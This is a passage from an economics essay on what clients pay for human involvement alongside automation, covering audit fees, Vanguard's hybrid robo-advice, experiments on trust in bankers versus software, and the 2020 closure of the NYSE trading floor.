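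It is also unclear whether a premium buys a better audit. McLennan and Park cite work showing that clients of reputable auditors got better prices for their shares when they went public, but a study of 103 such sales in New Zealand found no significant benefit from using a large auditor. One study found that clients' investors sued the largest American firms less often than the next tier, while another found that large British auditors attracted more lawsuits and criticism. *The impact of auditor brand name on auditor remuneration*, which deals with large private clients, questions whether clients can perceive any difference in quality. It suggests that the premium may instead come from the reputation the four firms gained through their large market share.

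On balance, the evidence suggests that at least some clients pay a premium for one auditor's name over another's. People did the checking at both large and small firms, so the premium is not for human oversight.

### Why an auditor's reputation may need a barrier to entry

Klein and Leffler expected a firm's margin to survive competition because newcomers would have to spend heavily on a brand before customers trusted them. McLennan and Park's model is less reassuring for auditors, because in it an honest reputation is worth protecting only if something keeps most other firms from acquiring one.

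In the model, all auditors do the same work at the same cost, but only some have a good reputation. Each client needs a loan, and the auditor discovers whether the client is sound. An unsound client can offer a bribe for a favourable report, perhaps disguised as a contract for other services. If the client later fails, an investigation reveals the truth, and an auditor who lied has to leave the industry.

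A reputable auditor weighs the bribe against the fees she might lose. Let f be her fee per period, δ the value today of a dollar due next period, and p the chance that the unsound client survives and nobody investigates. The smallest bribe she would accept is then

**(1 − p) × δf / (1 − δ)**

If an auditor charges $100,000 per audit, δ is 0.9 and the client has a 40% chance of surviving, her future fees are worth $900,000 today. She has a 60% chance of losing them, so she refuses any bribe below $540,000. If competition pushes the fee down to $40,000, her minimum bribe falls to $216,000, and a client willing to pay $300,000 could corrupt her. The model assumes that audits cost nothing to perform, so for a real auditor f would be the profit on each job.

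The fee depends on how many reputable auditors there are. The soundest clients gain most from an honest report, and they will pay a lot for one when few auditors can provide it. As the reputable group grows, it has to take on weaker clients, who value an honest report less, and eventually the fee falls. Once the group passes a certain size, the fee is too small to outweigh the bribes, and lenders have no reason to trust a famous auditor more than any other.

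McLennan and Park assume that an auditor cannot build a top reputation from nothing. The industry's history makes this plausible. Mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen cut the leading group from eight firms to four, and the survivors all descend from firms that spread across the country in the early twentieth century. Rules that make auditors less dependent on any one client let the reputable group grow larger before the system breaks down, but its size is still limited.

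If, as the theory holds, the margin that keeps auditors honest exists because few firms can enter the top group, a competition regulator who opens that group to more firms to lower fees may also make audits less trustworthy. Cheaper AI tools might help a small audit firm do excellent work, but in this model small firms already match the top group's quality and lack only its reputation.

### KPMG asks for a discount

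In 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest auditors, tried to lower the fee for its own audit by arguing that AI had made the work cheaper. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, a 2026 article that draws on people familiar with the talks, reports that KPMG International, the British-based organisation that coordinates KPMG's national firms, negotiated with its auditor, Grant Thornton UK. Michaela Peisger, a long-time KPMG audit partner who had just become the organisation's finance chief, led the negotiations.

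KPMG told its auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if the fee did not drop significantly. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton knew them well enough after several years to work faster. The fee fell 14% in dollar terms, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, though KPMG would have paid in sterling.

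Neither firm would discuss the negotiations. Grant Thornton said in its defence that good audits depend heavily on "expert human judgment", and that its fees cover its people and their technology. A few months earlier, its head of digital audit had written that the work was becoming "faster" and "smarter". KPMG said that AI can improve efficiency but also costs money to develop and run, and that it would probably affect audits mainly by improving their quality. KPMG's own clients may now press it for a similar discount.

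KPMG used three arguments at once, so AI may account for only part of the $59,000 discount. The price alone also doesn't show whether Grant Thornton's profit fell. If AI saved the firm $59,000 of work, its profit on the job and its reason to protect its reputation stayed the same. If AI saved less, the discount reduced the profit that is supposed to keep an auditor honest.

Few clients know as much about the cost of an audit as KPMG does. Klein and Leffler hoped that such buyers would treat a very low price as a warning, but KPMG used its knowledge to bargain. It may have been confident that Grant Thornton could do the same work for less, or it may have cared little about any difference in quality, since few outsiders lend money based on KPMG International's accounts.

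### What earlier research found about AI and audit fees

Research from before generative AI became widespread is mixed on whether clients share the savings. Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied the 36 largest American audit firms between 2010 and 2019, using employees' résumés to see which firms were hiring AI specialists. A typical increase in the share of such staff predicted fees 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three. It also predicted a 5% fall in the likelihood that a client would later have to correct its accounts. After four years, the firms also had about 7% fewer accounting employees, and the losses were concentrated among juniors.

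Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, disputed the findings on jobs. Using 407,000 résumés from 648 local audit offices, they compared changes at offices that hired their first AI specialist with changes at offices that had none. Offices that hired one ended up with 4.3% more auditors. When Law and Shen repeated the earlier analysis, the fall in job growth looked robust only if they controlled for both a firm's size and its membership of the top four. These two factors overlap heavily, which may have made the original result look stronger than it was.

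They agreed that AI use was associated with better audits. Offices with AI specialists judged more accurately which clients might soon fail and which had weak internal controls. But Law and Shen found no evidence that clients paid less in total, and the 11 audit partners they interviewed said that fees had not fallen. The partners blamed the high initial cost of the technology, the continuing need to meet audit standards, and rising pay.

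Both sets of data end in 2019, and the tools have changed a great deal since. KPMG's systems now include generative AI that helps auditors assess risks, design tests and write up their work. Fees have still kept rising. A November 2025 survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics, cited by the Irish Times, found that average audit fees in Europe had risen over the previous year in all but one country.

Rising fees are weak evidence that clients value human judgment, because wages, new rules and more complicated clients can all push fees up, and averages across countries don't separate these causes. The averages do show that KPMG's 14% discount was not yet typical. It was also far larger than the 2% that Fedyk and colleagues estimated, which suggests that how hard a client bargains may matter as much as what the software can do.

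### People, a signature or legal compliance

Most large companies buy audits mainly because the law requires them. They can choose their auditor but cannot go without one, so KPMG could threaten to replace Grant Thornton, its auditor, but not to stop having audits. When all audit firms face the same rules and investors trust only a few of them, fees can stay high even as audits become cheaper to perform.

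Where audits are optional, companies pay for a signature that lenders believe. The British companies whose ratings rose were getting the same checking as before, but having an audit meant something different once it was voluntary. The share prices of KPMG's clients during the tax shelter case suggest that part of a signature's value also comes from the auditor's ability to pay for mistakes. Both effects can occur even if a person hasn't done all the work, as long as lenders trust the result and the auditor can pay if it is wrong.

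Evidence that clients pay for human effort as such is harder to find. Minnis's data come closest. When he excluded compilations and compared audits only with reviews, companies with audits still paid lower interest. Independent accountants perform both services, so lenders seem to have rewarded the deeper examination. But an audit promises more than a review and exposes the accountant to greater legal liability, which may also explain the difference.

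Lenders probably do not care how many hours an audit takes. Law and Shen cite a case in which drones and counting software cut the time to count a client's stock from 681 hours to 19. An accurate count is equally useful to a bank however the auditor obtained it. The same reasoning does not extend to the judgment that Grant Thornton defends, because deciding whether a company will survive the year takes more than counting.

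To learn what clients would pay for that judgment, someone would have to offer them two audits with the same name and the same liability, only one of which a person had checked. The law rules that out for listed companies. Until someone can run the comparison, the clearest reason for an audit firm to keep experienced people on the work is the risk to the firm itself. If software misses a fraud, the firm can lose both the lawsuit and its other clients, so a careful partner may be worth her salary even if no client would pay extra for her.

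## Financial advice: human advisers added to automated portfolios

Unlike listed companies buying an audit, investors can choose whether to pay for a person's judgment. Vanguard, one of the largest American investment companies, sells automated portfolio management with or without a human adviser. The same subsidiary provides both services and must act in its clients' best interest in both, so reputation and legal duty probably don't explain the difference in price.

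### How automated advice works

An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, is software that chooses and manages a client's investments. The client answers questions about age, savings, plans and attitude to risk. The software then picks a mix of shares and bonds and buys funds to match. When markets move, it rebalances the portfolio by selling some of whatever has grown beyond its planned proportion and buying more of the rest.

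Vanguard's automated service, Digital Advisor, mostly invested in four broad index funds, according to Vanguard (2021). It chose the mix based on the client's age, marital status, planned retirement age and attitude to risk, rated on a five-level scale from very conservative to very aggressive. The service had no human advisers for individual clients.

In a hybrid service, software drafts the plan and runs the portfolio, while a human adviser explains the plan, helps the client set it up and stays in touch afterwards. The adviser may also help with taxes, debts and inheritance. In 2021, Vanguard's hybrid clients had to approve their plan and any change to it, while its automated service, Digital Advisor, had full discretion to trade towards the client's goals. The research institute Brookings describes human advisers as a way to attract people who do not trust algorithms alone with important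 decisions.

### What the adviser adds to the price

For clients who hold only index funds, Vanguard (2026) lists yearly fees of 0.20% of the client's money for its automated service and 0.35% for its hybrid service. After Vanguard subtracts what it already earns from the funds in the account, the fees are about 0.15% and 0.30%, according to its guide for investors. The adviser therefore adds 0.15 percentage points both before and after the reduction. Traditional full-service advisers charged about 1% in a 2024 survey by Kitces, a research firm for financial planners. NerdWallet's *Vanguard Personal Advisor Review 2024* lists the fees of three other hybrid services.

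| Service | Yearly fee | Cost a year on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, automated (2026) | 0.20% | $200, or about $150 after the reduction |
| Vanguard, hybrid (2026) | 0.35% | $350, or about $300 after the reduction |
| Schwab, hybrid (2024) | $30 a month, plus $300 to join | $360, or $660 in the first year |
| Betterment, hybrid (2024) | 0.40% | $400 |
| Empower, hybrid (2024) | 0.89% | $890 |
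| Traditional adviser (2024) | about 1% | about $1,000 |

The funds' own charges are extra. A Vanguard client with $100,000 pays about $150 a year to have an adviser as well as the software, and still pays less than a third of the traditional price.

In June 2026, Vanguard's clients had $456 billion in its hybrid service and $31 billion in its automated one. The hybrid service's fee is 0.15 percentage points higher, so its clients pay up to $684 million a year more than they would for software alone. The actual figure is probably lower, because the largest accounts get discounts and workplace retirement plans can have different fees.

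People actually pay this money, whereas a survey records only what they say they would pay. But some customers may never have compared the two services, because the hybrid was running by 2014 and Vanguard didn't launch the automated version until 2019. Quartz reported that most of the hybrid's money came from existing Vanguard customers who had switched to it. The $150 also pays for help with taxes and other planning, so it isn't purely the price of having a person involved in the portfolio.

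### How a better adviser affects clients

In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied about 50,000 clients of a large American hybrid service between 2014 and 2018. An earlier version, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's, and Greig works for Vanguard. The average client was 64 years old and had about $758,000 in the service.

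Everyone in this service had an adviser, so the researchers compared the clients of different advisers. Comparing people who chose an adviser with people who did not would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in wealth and nervousness. The service matched each new client with an adviser who had room for more clients and was free for a first call at a suitable time, regardless of how good the adviser was at keeping clients. As a result, clients of different advisers had similar wealth, portfolios and past returns, with only small differences in age, sex and time with the company.

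The researchers rated each adviser by the share of clients who stayed, then split the advisers into a high-retention half and a low-retention half. When studying the effect on one client, they left that client out of the adviser's rating so that the client's own decision couldn't affect it. For an adviser with 100 clients, the rating would be based on the other 99.

| | High-retention advisers | Low-retention advisers |
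|---|---|---|
| Clients still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Clients who quit in an average month | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| Clients who quit in a month when their average return so far was negative | 0.43% | 0.62% |
| Time in meetings per client | 133 minutes a year | 115 minutes a year |

Some advisers kept more clients than others, but advisers did not differ significantly in their effect on clients' portfolios or returns.

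High-retention advisers seem to have kept clients by getting in touch early. They arranged more meetings in ordinary times, while low-retention advisers became busier after markets fell, when some clients had already lost confidence. Clients of low-retention advisers spent about 16% more time on the service's website. When they quit, they more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the method, while clients who left high-retention advisers more often complained about cost and performance.

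The study doesn't show whether advisers persuade people to sign up, because everyone had to meet one before joining. New clients went to high- and low-retention advisers at nearly the same rate, so it is unlikely that low-retention advisers lost more clients because they had talked more reluctant people into joining.

The meeting times give a rough idea of whether the extra fee covers the cost of the adviser. At today's difference of 0.15 percentage points, the study's average client would pay about $1,140 a year for roughly two hours of meetings. A client with $100,000 would pay $150 for the same time, or about $70 an hour, and that also has to cover preparation and other work. This may be why Vanguard required at least $50,000 and gave its smaller hybrid clients a shared pool of advisers instead of a dedicated one.

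### Discomfort, pessimism and uncertainty

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person. In psychology experiments, people have continued to prefer a human forecaster after watching an algorithm do better. In 2023, Greig and colleagues divided this reluctance into three parts: clients may remain uncomfortable while software manages their money, they may be pessimistic about how much it will earn, and they may be unsure of its ability, so that one bad month shakes their confidence.

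The researchers told these apart by looking at when clients quit. Discomfort and pessimism make clients more likely to leave even in good months. Uncertainty makes them react more strongly to bad ones, because someone without a firm opinion learns more from each new result. In the model, a client revises her estimate of what the service earns her, compared with investing alone, as follows:

**new estimate = old estimate + (latest result − old estimate) ÷ (n + 1)**

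Here n is the number of months of past results that her present confidence is equivalent to. If n is 9, she moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result, and if n is 99, only a hundredth.

Clients of high-retention advisers were about 23% less likely to quit in good markets, and their increase in quitting when markets fell was 90% smaller. To separate discomfort from pessimism, the researchers looked at experienced clients, who had seen enough results to correct any initial pessimism. High-retention advisers still reduced quitting among these clients by 21%, which suggests that advisers help mainly by easing discomfort.

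That inference looks weaker in the later version, which uses each client's own returns instead of the market's. Experienced clients of low-retention advisers reacted to a bad month almost as strongly as newer clients did, so their opinions of the service may not have settled.

In 2025, Greig and colleagues assumed that every client began with a correct idea of average returns, so they no longer estimated pessimism, only comfort and certainty. Clients of high-retention advisers started out as confident as if they had seen about 20 years of results, compared with 12 years for the others. The added comfort was worth as much to them as an extra return of 0.3% a year, about what the service costs.

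In the model, moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth 9.6% of initial wealth to a client, or $9,600 on $100,000. About 90% of that gain would remain if the high-retention adviser provided the extra comfort but not the extra certainty. The company gains much less, about $160 in lifetime fees according to the paper's table and $260 according to its text.

It is hard to believe that anyone would pay the $9,600. The model's estimates imply that only about a quarter of it is the added comfort itself. The rest comes from clients staying about ten months longer in a service that the model values at roughly 0.6% of their wealth every month, or more than 7% a year. Part of this value is the gap in returns between advised clients and people who managed their own money, some of whom held only cash. Investors were not randomly assigned to these groups. The difference in how many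 clients quit is much firmer evidence, though it compares better advisers with worse ones and can't show how clients would behave without an adviser.

### An experiment with and without a banker

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared advice with and without a human adviser. The researchers worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was exploring whether to let customers invest in personal loans. They trained software on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and its predictions were right for 73% of loans outside the training data.

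In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, once alone and once after seeing the software's risk rating. The bankers had the final say, and 30% of their final recommendations differed from the software's. The bankers' recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the software's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

That autumn the researchers recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer received €100 for each of ten loans and chose whether to invest it, first without advice and then with it. A lottery gave some of them the real outcome of one decision, so they had a reason to choose carefully. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of three kinds of advice:

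| What customers heard about the source | Customers | Where the advice came from |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 45 | Software |
| A banker working with software | 42 | The bankers' most common recommendation after seeing the software's rating |
| A banker | 43 | The same recommendation, without mention of the software |

On the four loans where the software and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from software alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, a banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The increase was about 21 points for riskier loans and about 9 points for safer ones, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

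Customers who knew the banker was involved also earned about 45% more, the researchers estimate, and nearly all of the gain came from riskier loans. The estimate is based on logarithms, which give great weight to avoiding very small payoffs, so it does not mean that the average customer took home 45% more euros. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, whether they came from the software or the bankers. If most had been wrong, customers who trusted the banker would have been worse off.

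### Why customers followed the banker

Customers followed the advice about as often when they thought it came from a banker alone as when they thought it came from a banker and software together. The combination therefore does not seem to have impressed them, although they might have expected it to make fewer mistakes than software alone.

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in a 2024 online experiment, with 87 participants in the final analysis. Everyone received the same advice and heard that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed it 71% of the time when a banker was involved and 65% when one was not, a difference of about 7 points after adjustments. Before learning who would advise them, they guessed that software would be right about 70% of the time and that a banker working alone would do worse. Their expectations about accuracy did not explain why they followed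 the advice more when a banker was involved.

Emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and secure people felt relying on the adviser, was a better explanation. Among participants unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement increased this trust, and people who felt more of it followed the advice more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker served as an emotional cue rather than a sign of better advice.

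The evidence that people follow a human more is stronger than the evidence about why. The participants reported their trust after making their decisions, and those decisions may have influenced their answers. Answers to the three questions about the adviser's competence were also so inconsistent with one another that the researchers dropped one question. The study could easily have missed a modest effect of perceived competence.

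### Paying for a human who changes nothing

The bank's customers paid nothing for advice, so the experiment cannot show how much they would pay for a banker. Yang and colleagues suggest only that greater reliance on advice may eventually make people willing to pay more for it. Vanguard's clients do pay more, although their advisers had no measurable effect on the portfolios. Customers seem willing to pay for a human adviser even when the adviser doesn't change the software's decisions.

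This can still be a good purchase, because an investor who would otherwise sell everything in a crash may gain a lot from an adviser who talks him out of it. But that adviser is overseeing the client, not the software. The extra $150 therefore pays for reassurance and planning, and is an oversight premium only to the extent that clients pay it because they believe someone is checking the portfolio.

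This distinction affects whom a firm hires. A service that earns its fee by keeping clients calm will look for advisers who call often and explain things well. It has little reason to hire people who could spot faults in the software, or to give them time to look. In the hypothetical claims firm, nominal review was more profitable because customers could not tell it from real review. In financial advice, some customers may not be looking for review at all, and the adviser's presence could make them more likely to follow the software when it is wrong.

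The bankers at the German bank had real authority to overrule the software and often did, but accuracy did not improve. A firm would therefore have had reason to employ them to get customers to follow its advice, but not to profit from fewer errors.

### Whether the extra fee lasts

Betterment began with software and later added human advisers. InvestmentNews' *A human touch in a digital world* describes an adviser who joined Betterment after trying the service as a customer. The software found clients and handled investing and compliance, which left him free to advise. Vanguard already had a hybrid service and added a cheaper automated one. Wealthfront stayed fully automated, and Yang and colleagues still listed it that way in 2025. Quartz described its approach as a bet that young customers would rather work things out in an app than talk to an adviser.

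Hybrid services took nearly 64% of global robo-advice revenue in 2023, according to the trade publication Advisor Perspectives (2025). It also reports that the American bank Regions kept more of its clients after adding human advisers. These are weak signs of what customers prefer. Hybrids charge more per dollar invested, so their share of revenue overstates their share of the money managed, and evidence from surviving companies leaves out those that failed.

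Vanguard's prices are better evidence. Its hybrid service charged 0.30% or less when Rossi and Utkus (2020) studied it in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*. In 2021 the fee still started at 0.30%, while the automated service cost about 0.15%. When Vanguard later replaced the hybrid with a similar service, it told clients they would pay essentially the same, around $30 for every $10,000. The fee before reductions was 0.35% in both 2024 and August 2026. Vanguard has therefore been able to charge about twice as much for the version with a human adviser for at least five years, while also offering the cheaper automated version.

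The steady fee doesn't prove that the adviser is profitable. Vanguard's funds own the company, and investors own the funds, so it has less reason than most companies to charge more than its costs. Its hybrid is also a cheap rival to traditional advisers. For a firm that charges 1% for a human adviser, a competitor charging 0.35% for a human adviser with software is a greater threat than software alone.

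General-purpose chatbots are a newer threat. Roberts (2026) reports in Fortune that investors now ask tools such as Claude for advice on managing their wealth. But in a survey described in Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI*, 52% of Americans preferred to talk to a human about their finances, and only 10% would choose an AI tool alone. As in other surveys of this kind, respondents did not have to pay for the option they chose.

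Studies differ on how good the chatbots' advice is. In a study reported by King's College London, nine AI models and 190 professional advisers chose portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Most of the models were more cautious than the professionals, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that people who followed advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would move closer to what economic theory recommends, with more money in diversified share funds, less risk as they aged and larger savings for emergencies.

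A chatbot's ability to win people's trust may matter more to hybrid services than the quality of its advice. The German bank's software gave customers a rating and a recommendation but could not hold a conversation. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, let people consult a chatbot while choosing between two imaginary funds, one plainly better than the other. The chatbot raised the share who chose the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and cut it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund had significantly less influence. If chatbots can also calm investors when markets fall, which this experiment did not test, hybrid services may struggle to keep charging the extra $150.

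## The New York Stock Exchange floor: human traders in an electronic market

Vanguard's clients pay for an adviser they can talk to, but the human traders at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) may help millions of investors who never deal with them or pay them. Computers carry out almost all share trading in the United States. According to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023), the NYSE is the only one of the country's 13 stock exchanges that still has human traders on a floor. The exchange closed that floor for two months in 2020 because of the pandemic, which let researchers compare the market with and without floor traders.

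### What people on the floor still do

A company that goes public lists its shares on an exchange. Investors can trade the shares in many other places, but the listing exchange runs the auctions that set each day's opening and closing prices. Funds use the closing price to value what they own, so an error in it affects people who didn't trade that day.

Each company listed on the NYSE has a designated market maker, a trader who must keep the market in its shares orderly, partly by continuously offering to buy and sell them. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, explain that algorithms do most of this work and that the exchange's rules require market makers to use them. People step in mainly at the opening and closing auctions and when prices become unstable. Floor brokers, by contrast, trade for clients such as funds and banks, and they pick up information by talking to other people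 on the floor.

Floor brokers can also enter, change or cancel a client's "D-Order" for the 4:00 closing auction until ten seconds before the close, whereas most traders must enter their orders by 3:50 and cannot change them afterwards. D-Orders make up about a third of the closing auction. In the American market as a whole, people handle only about 1% to 2% of trading, according to *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means* (Bentsen, Greene and Kolchin, 2020), a podcast from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group.

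The market maker comes closest to overseeing software, because he can take over an auction and run it by hand. The exchange promotes this as a strength, and NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) describes market makers as adding "human judgement" when a price is especially hard to set. After they returned from four weeks of remote work that winter, the auctions that restart trading after a sharp price move produced prices closer to those of the next two minutes. But the market was also busier and more volatile by then, and the exchange did not compare its auctions with those of other exchanges.

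### What happened when the floor closed

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the 2020 closure as a better test. From 23 March, floor brokers could not execute trades, and market makers could take part only remotely and electronically. The researchers compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, its all-electronic rival, before and after that date. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

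**effect of the closure = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that the cost of trading rose from 0.10% to 0.16% for NYSE stocks and from 0.10% to 0.15% for Nasdaq stocks. The method would attribute the shared rise of 0.05 percentage points to the pandemic and the remaining 0.01 to the floor's closure.

The researchers measured the spread, which is the gap between the best price at which a trader can buy and the best price at which she can sell, and the pricing error, which is how far a share's price temporarily deviates from its estimated value. They also looked at how well the auctions worked.

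Spreads and pricing errors rose for NYSE stocks relative to Nasdaq stocks. The University at Buffalo, where Roesch teaches, puts the rise in pricing errors at 2% to 6%. These are percentages of the error, not the share price, so a typical error of 10 cents would grow to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents. Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* summarises an earlier version of the study, in which the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when setting a price is least routine.

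The floor reopened in two stages, and Brogaard and colleagues compared them to investigate why people mattered. On 26 May about 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the usual number, came back without any market makers, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020). Bloomberg Law's *NYSE Will Reopen Trading Floor to Some Market Makers Wednesday* (2020) reported that a couple of dozen market makers would join them on 17 June. The market makers could run auctions by hand but could not accept spoken bids, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020). Any benefit from the May reopening had to come from the brokers, since nobody was yet running auctions by hand.

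Brogaard and colleagues conclude that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch gives a second reason for using human traders: clients can leave a broker some freedom to decide how to trade. The exchange's own figures for 26 May also favor the floor, though a single day is very little evidence. NYSE reported that its opening prices strayed 5% less from later trading than in the previous week, while Nasdaq's strayed 1% more.

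If this explanation is right, the floor is useful mainly because of what its traders know, and less because they catch a computer's mistakes. For example, a broker might learn in conversation that a large seller is waiting, before anyone has entered an order that an algorithm could read.

### Whether the pandemic explains the result

March 2020 was one of the most turbulent months in stock market history, so trading might have worsened even with the floor open. The exchange's own researchers compared the weeks before and after the closure and found that spreads had widened. But as the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) points out, share prices crashed before the closure and recovered after it. A simple comparison of the two periods can't separate the closure's effect on spreads from the effect of the crisis.

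Comparing NYSE stocks with Nasdaq stocks removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, but not the effect of a shock that hit NYSE companies harder. Nasdaq has more technology companies, while the NYSE listed companies such as Boeing and General Motors, and the pandemic affected software and aircraft makers differently. Matching each NYSE stock with a similar Nasdaq stock reduces this problem. But SIFMA found that spreads across the market widened by 53% during the turmoil, so even a slight mismatch between the groups could produce a difference of a few per cent.

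The reopenings are less open to this objection. If trading improves on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq just as people return to the floor, the pandemic is a less likely explanation, because its effects would have to ease more for NYSE companies than for Nasdaq companies on the same dates.

The temporary closure may still not show how the market would work if the floor closed permanently. *COVID-19 and market structure dynamics* (2021) found significantly less algorithmic trading while the floor was closed, so some of the software that might have replaced the floor traders was also missing from the market. With more time, trading firms might also have written programs to do part of the brokers' work.

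### Evidence that the floor adds little

The closure must have looked largely symbolic to many investors. McCrank (2020), in *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, reported that the exchanges had no major technical failures without their trading floors, despite record volumes.

Nasdaq's chief economist went further in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh, 2020), arguing that a human trader with special advantages makes the market worse for everyone else. He showed that spreads in large companies' shares were narrower on Nasdaq throughout March 2020, but his figures support his argument less well when used to compare the weeks before and after the NYSE floor closed. Around the start of the trading day, Nasdaq's spreads were 48% lower while the floor was open and 38% lower after it closed, which suggests that the floor had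 not been helping. Near the end of the trading day, however, Nasdaq's advantage grew from 13% to 25% after the floor closed, as one would expect if the floor had been keeping NYSE spreads down.

Hu and Murphy found that the NYSE's closing auction improved in some ways while the trading floor was closed. In the last minutes of the day, the exchange publishes running estimates of the auction's closing price and volume. At 3:55, the estimated volume was 56% of the final volume when the floor was open and 84% when it was closed. The error in the estimated price fell by about 31% with the floor closed. These gains disappeared when the floor reopened, and Nasdaq's auctions showed no significant change over the same period.

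The improvement probably had more to do with the absence of D-Orders than with the absence of human judgment. The exchange leaves D-Orders out of its estimates until 3:55, and brokers can change them almost until the close. The estimates were more complete during the closure because there were no D-Orders. The exchange could get much of the same benefit by keeping its brokers but ending their D-Order privileges. The closure removed the people and the D-Orders at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

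The two studies can both be right, because Hu and Murphy's estimates describe what traders know before the closing auction, while Brogaard and colleagues also measured trading during the rest of the day. Hu and Murphy suggest that the floor's privileges at the close may partly subsidise the market-making firms, which in return have to keep spreads narrow all day.

### Who pays for the floor

Some traders clearly pay to use a floor broker. The exchange can charge more than twice as much for a D-Order as for an ordinary order in the closing auction. The NYSE reportedly earned $149 million from auction fees in 2018, and Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders brought in between $52 million and $101 million of that. The lower figure is 35% of the total, the same as D-Orders' share of the volume, so it includes no premium. Any amount above it is a premium, but mostly for the right to act late, which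 the exchange's rules deny to other traders.

Clients also seem to need few brokers to get what they want. According to SIFMA, D-Orders already made up 19.1% of the closing auction on 26 May, when a quarter of the brokers were back, compared with 32.9% before the closure.

If traders valued the floor highly, many should have taken their business elsewhere when it closed. In May 2020, Bentsen and colleagues reported no significant loss of market share for the NYSE. SIFMA's later figures show a larger fall, from 24.3% of US stock trading in the first quarter to 21.8% in the second. But trading was moving from exchanges in general to private venues. If exchanges had lost business only in proportion to their size, the NYSE's share would have fallen by about 1.6 points, so the closure might explain the remaining 0.9. The decline began to reverse in June, after the floor had reopened.

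Most people who benefit from better prices on the NYSE do not pay for its floor. Mackintosh reports that the NYSE handled only about 25% of the trading in its listed shares in March 2020. An investor who bought those shares on a rival exchange could still get a more accurate price because of what the floor traders had learned, but the NYSE earned no trading fee.

The savings are also small for each person. If investors in a hypothetical company trade $200 million of its shares a day and lose 0.02% of that to spreads, they lose $40,000 a day, or about $10 million a year. If human traders reduced that loss by 5%, investors would save $500,000 a year, or $5 for each of 100,000 investors. Few would notice, and none would have a reason to pay for the floor on their own, since they would get the saving whether or not they paid.

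The company chooses the exchange and pays the listing fee, but it receives none of the $500,000 directly. It gains only if lower trading costs lead investors to pay more for its shares. A private company that buys an audit, by contrast, may benefit directly by getting a cheaper loan.

### How companies choose an exchange

General Motors left the NYSE for Nasdaq in November 2026 after more than a century. Jim Cain, its director of financial communications, called the quality of trading on the two exchanges "very similar" and said the move would help GM attract new investors by making it eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq (Marketplace, *Why do companies switch stock exchanges?*, 2026). Hilton moved the same month, and Walmart had moved a year earlier. Companies also like Nasdaq's association with technology. GM's finance chief called Nasdaq "a natural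 home" for a technology-driven business (Reuters, *GM moves to Nasdaq as first legacy automaker on the exchange*, 2026).

The sums involved make this preference easy to understand. At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent saving of $500,000 a year is worth about $10 million today. GM was worth about $64.4 billion when it announced the move, so a 1% rise in its share price would be worth $644 million to its shareholders. The shares rose 6% that day, according to Brady (2026), in *Why GM and Hilton are ditching the NYSE for Nasdaq*, although other news may also have affected the price.

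The NYSE responds to such companies by saying its market is calmer. A spokesperson told Brady that companies leaving to join the Nasdaq-100 had seen lower valuations relative to their peers and more volatile shares. The calculation apparently rests on 21 companies over 40 years. It also can't isolate the floor's effect, because these companies changed exchange and index together, and often business strategy too.

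Companies also move in the other direction. NYSE (2026) counted nine transfers to its exchange that year, worth $500 billion in total, and Brady names AstraZeneca and Kraft Heinz among them. James Angel, a finance professor who has advised Nasdaq, told Marketplace that some companies move to the NYSE for its prestige, and that sometimes a new finance chief prefers one exchange. Neither reason depends on how well floor traders do their work.

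Even a higher listing fee at the NYSE would not show how much companies pay for human judgment, because the fee also buys a famous name and publicity. The entrepreneur Brad Jacobs, who had rung the exchange's opening bell a dozen times, told Brady that being listed there helped his companies build a strong brand. The exchange also broadcasts a daily show with features from the trading floor. A company that values this attention has a reason to want people on the floor, but it would get much the same publicity even if those people had no influence on prices.

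## Airline cockpits: what the second pilot is worth to passengers and insurers

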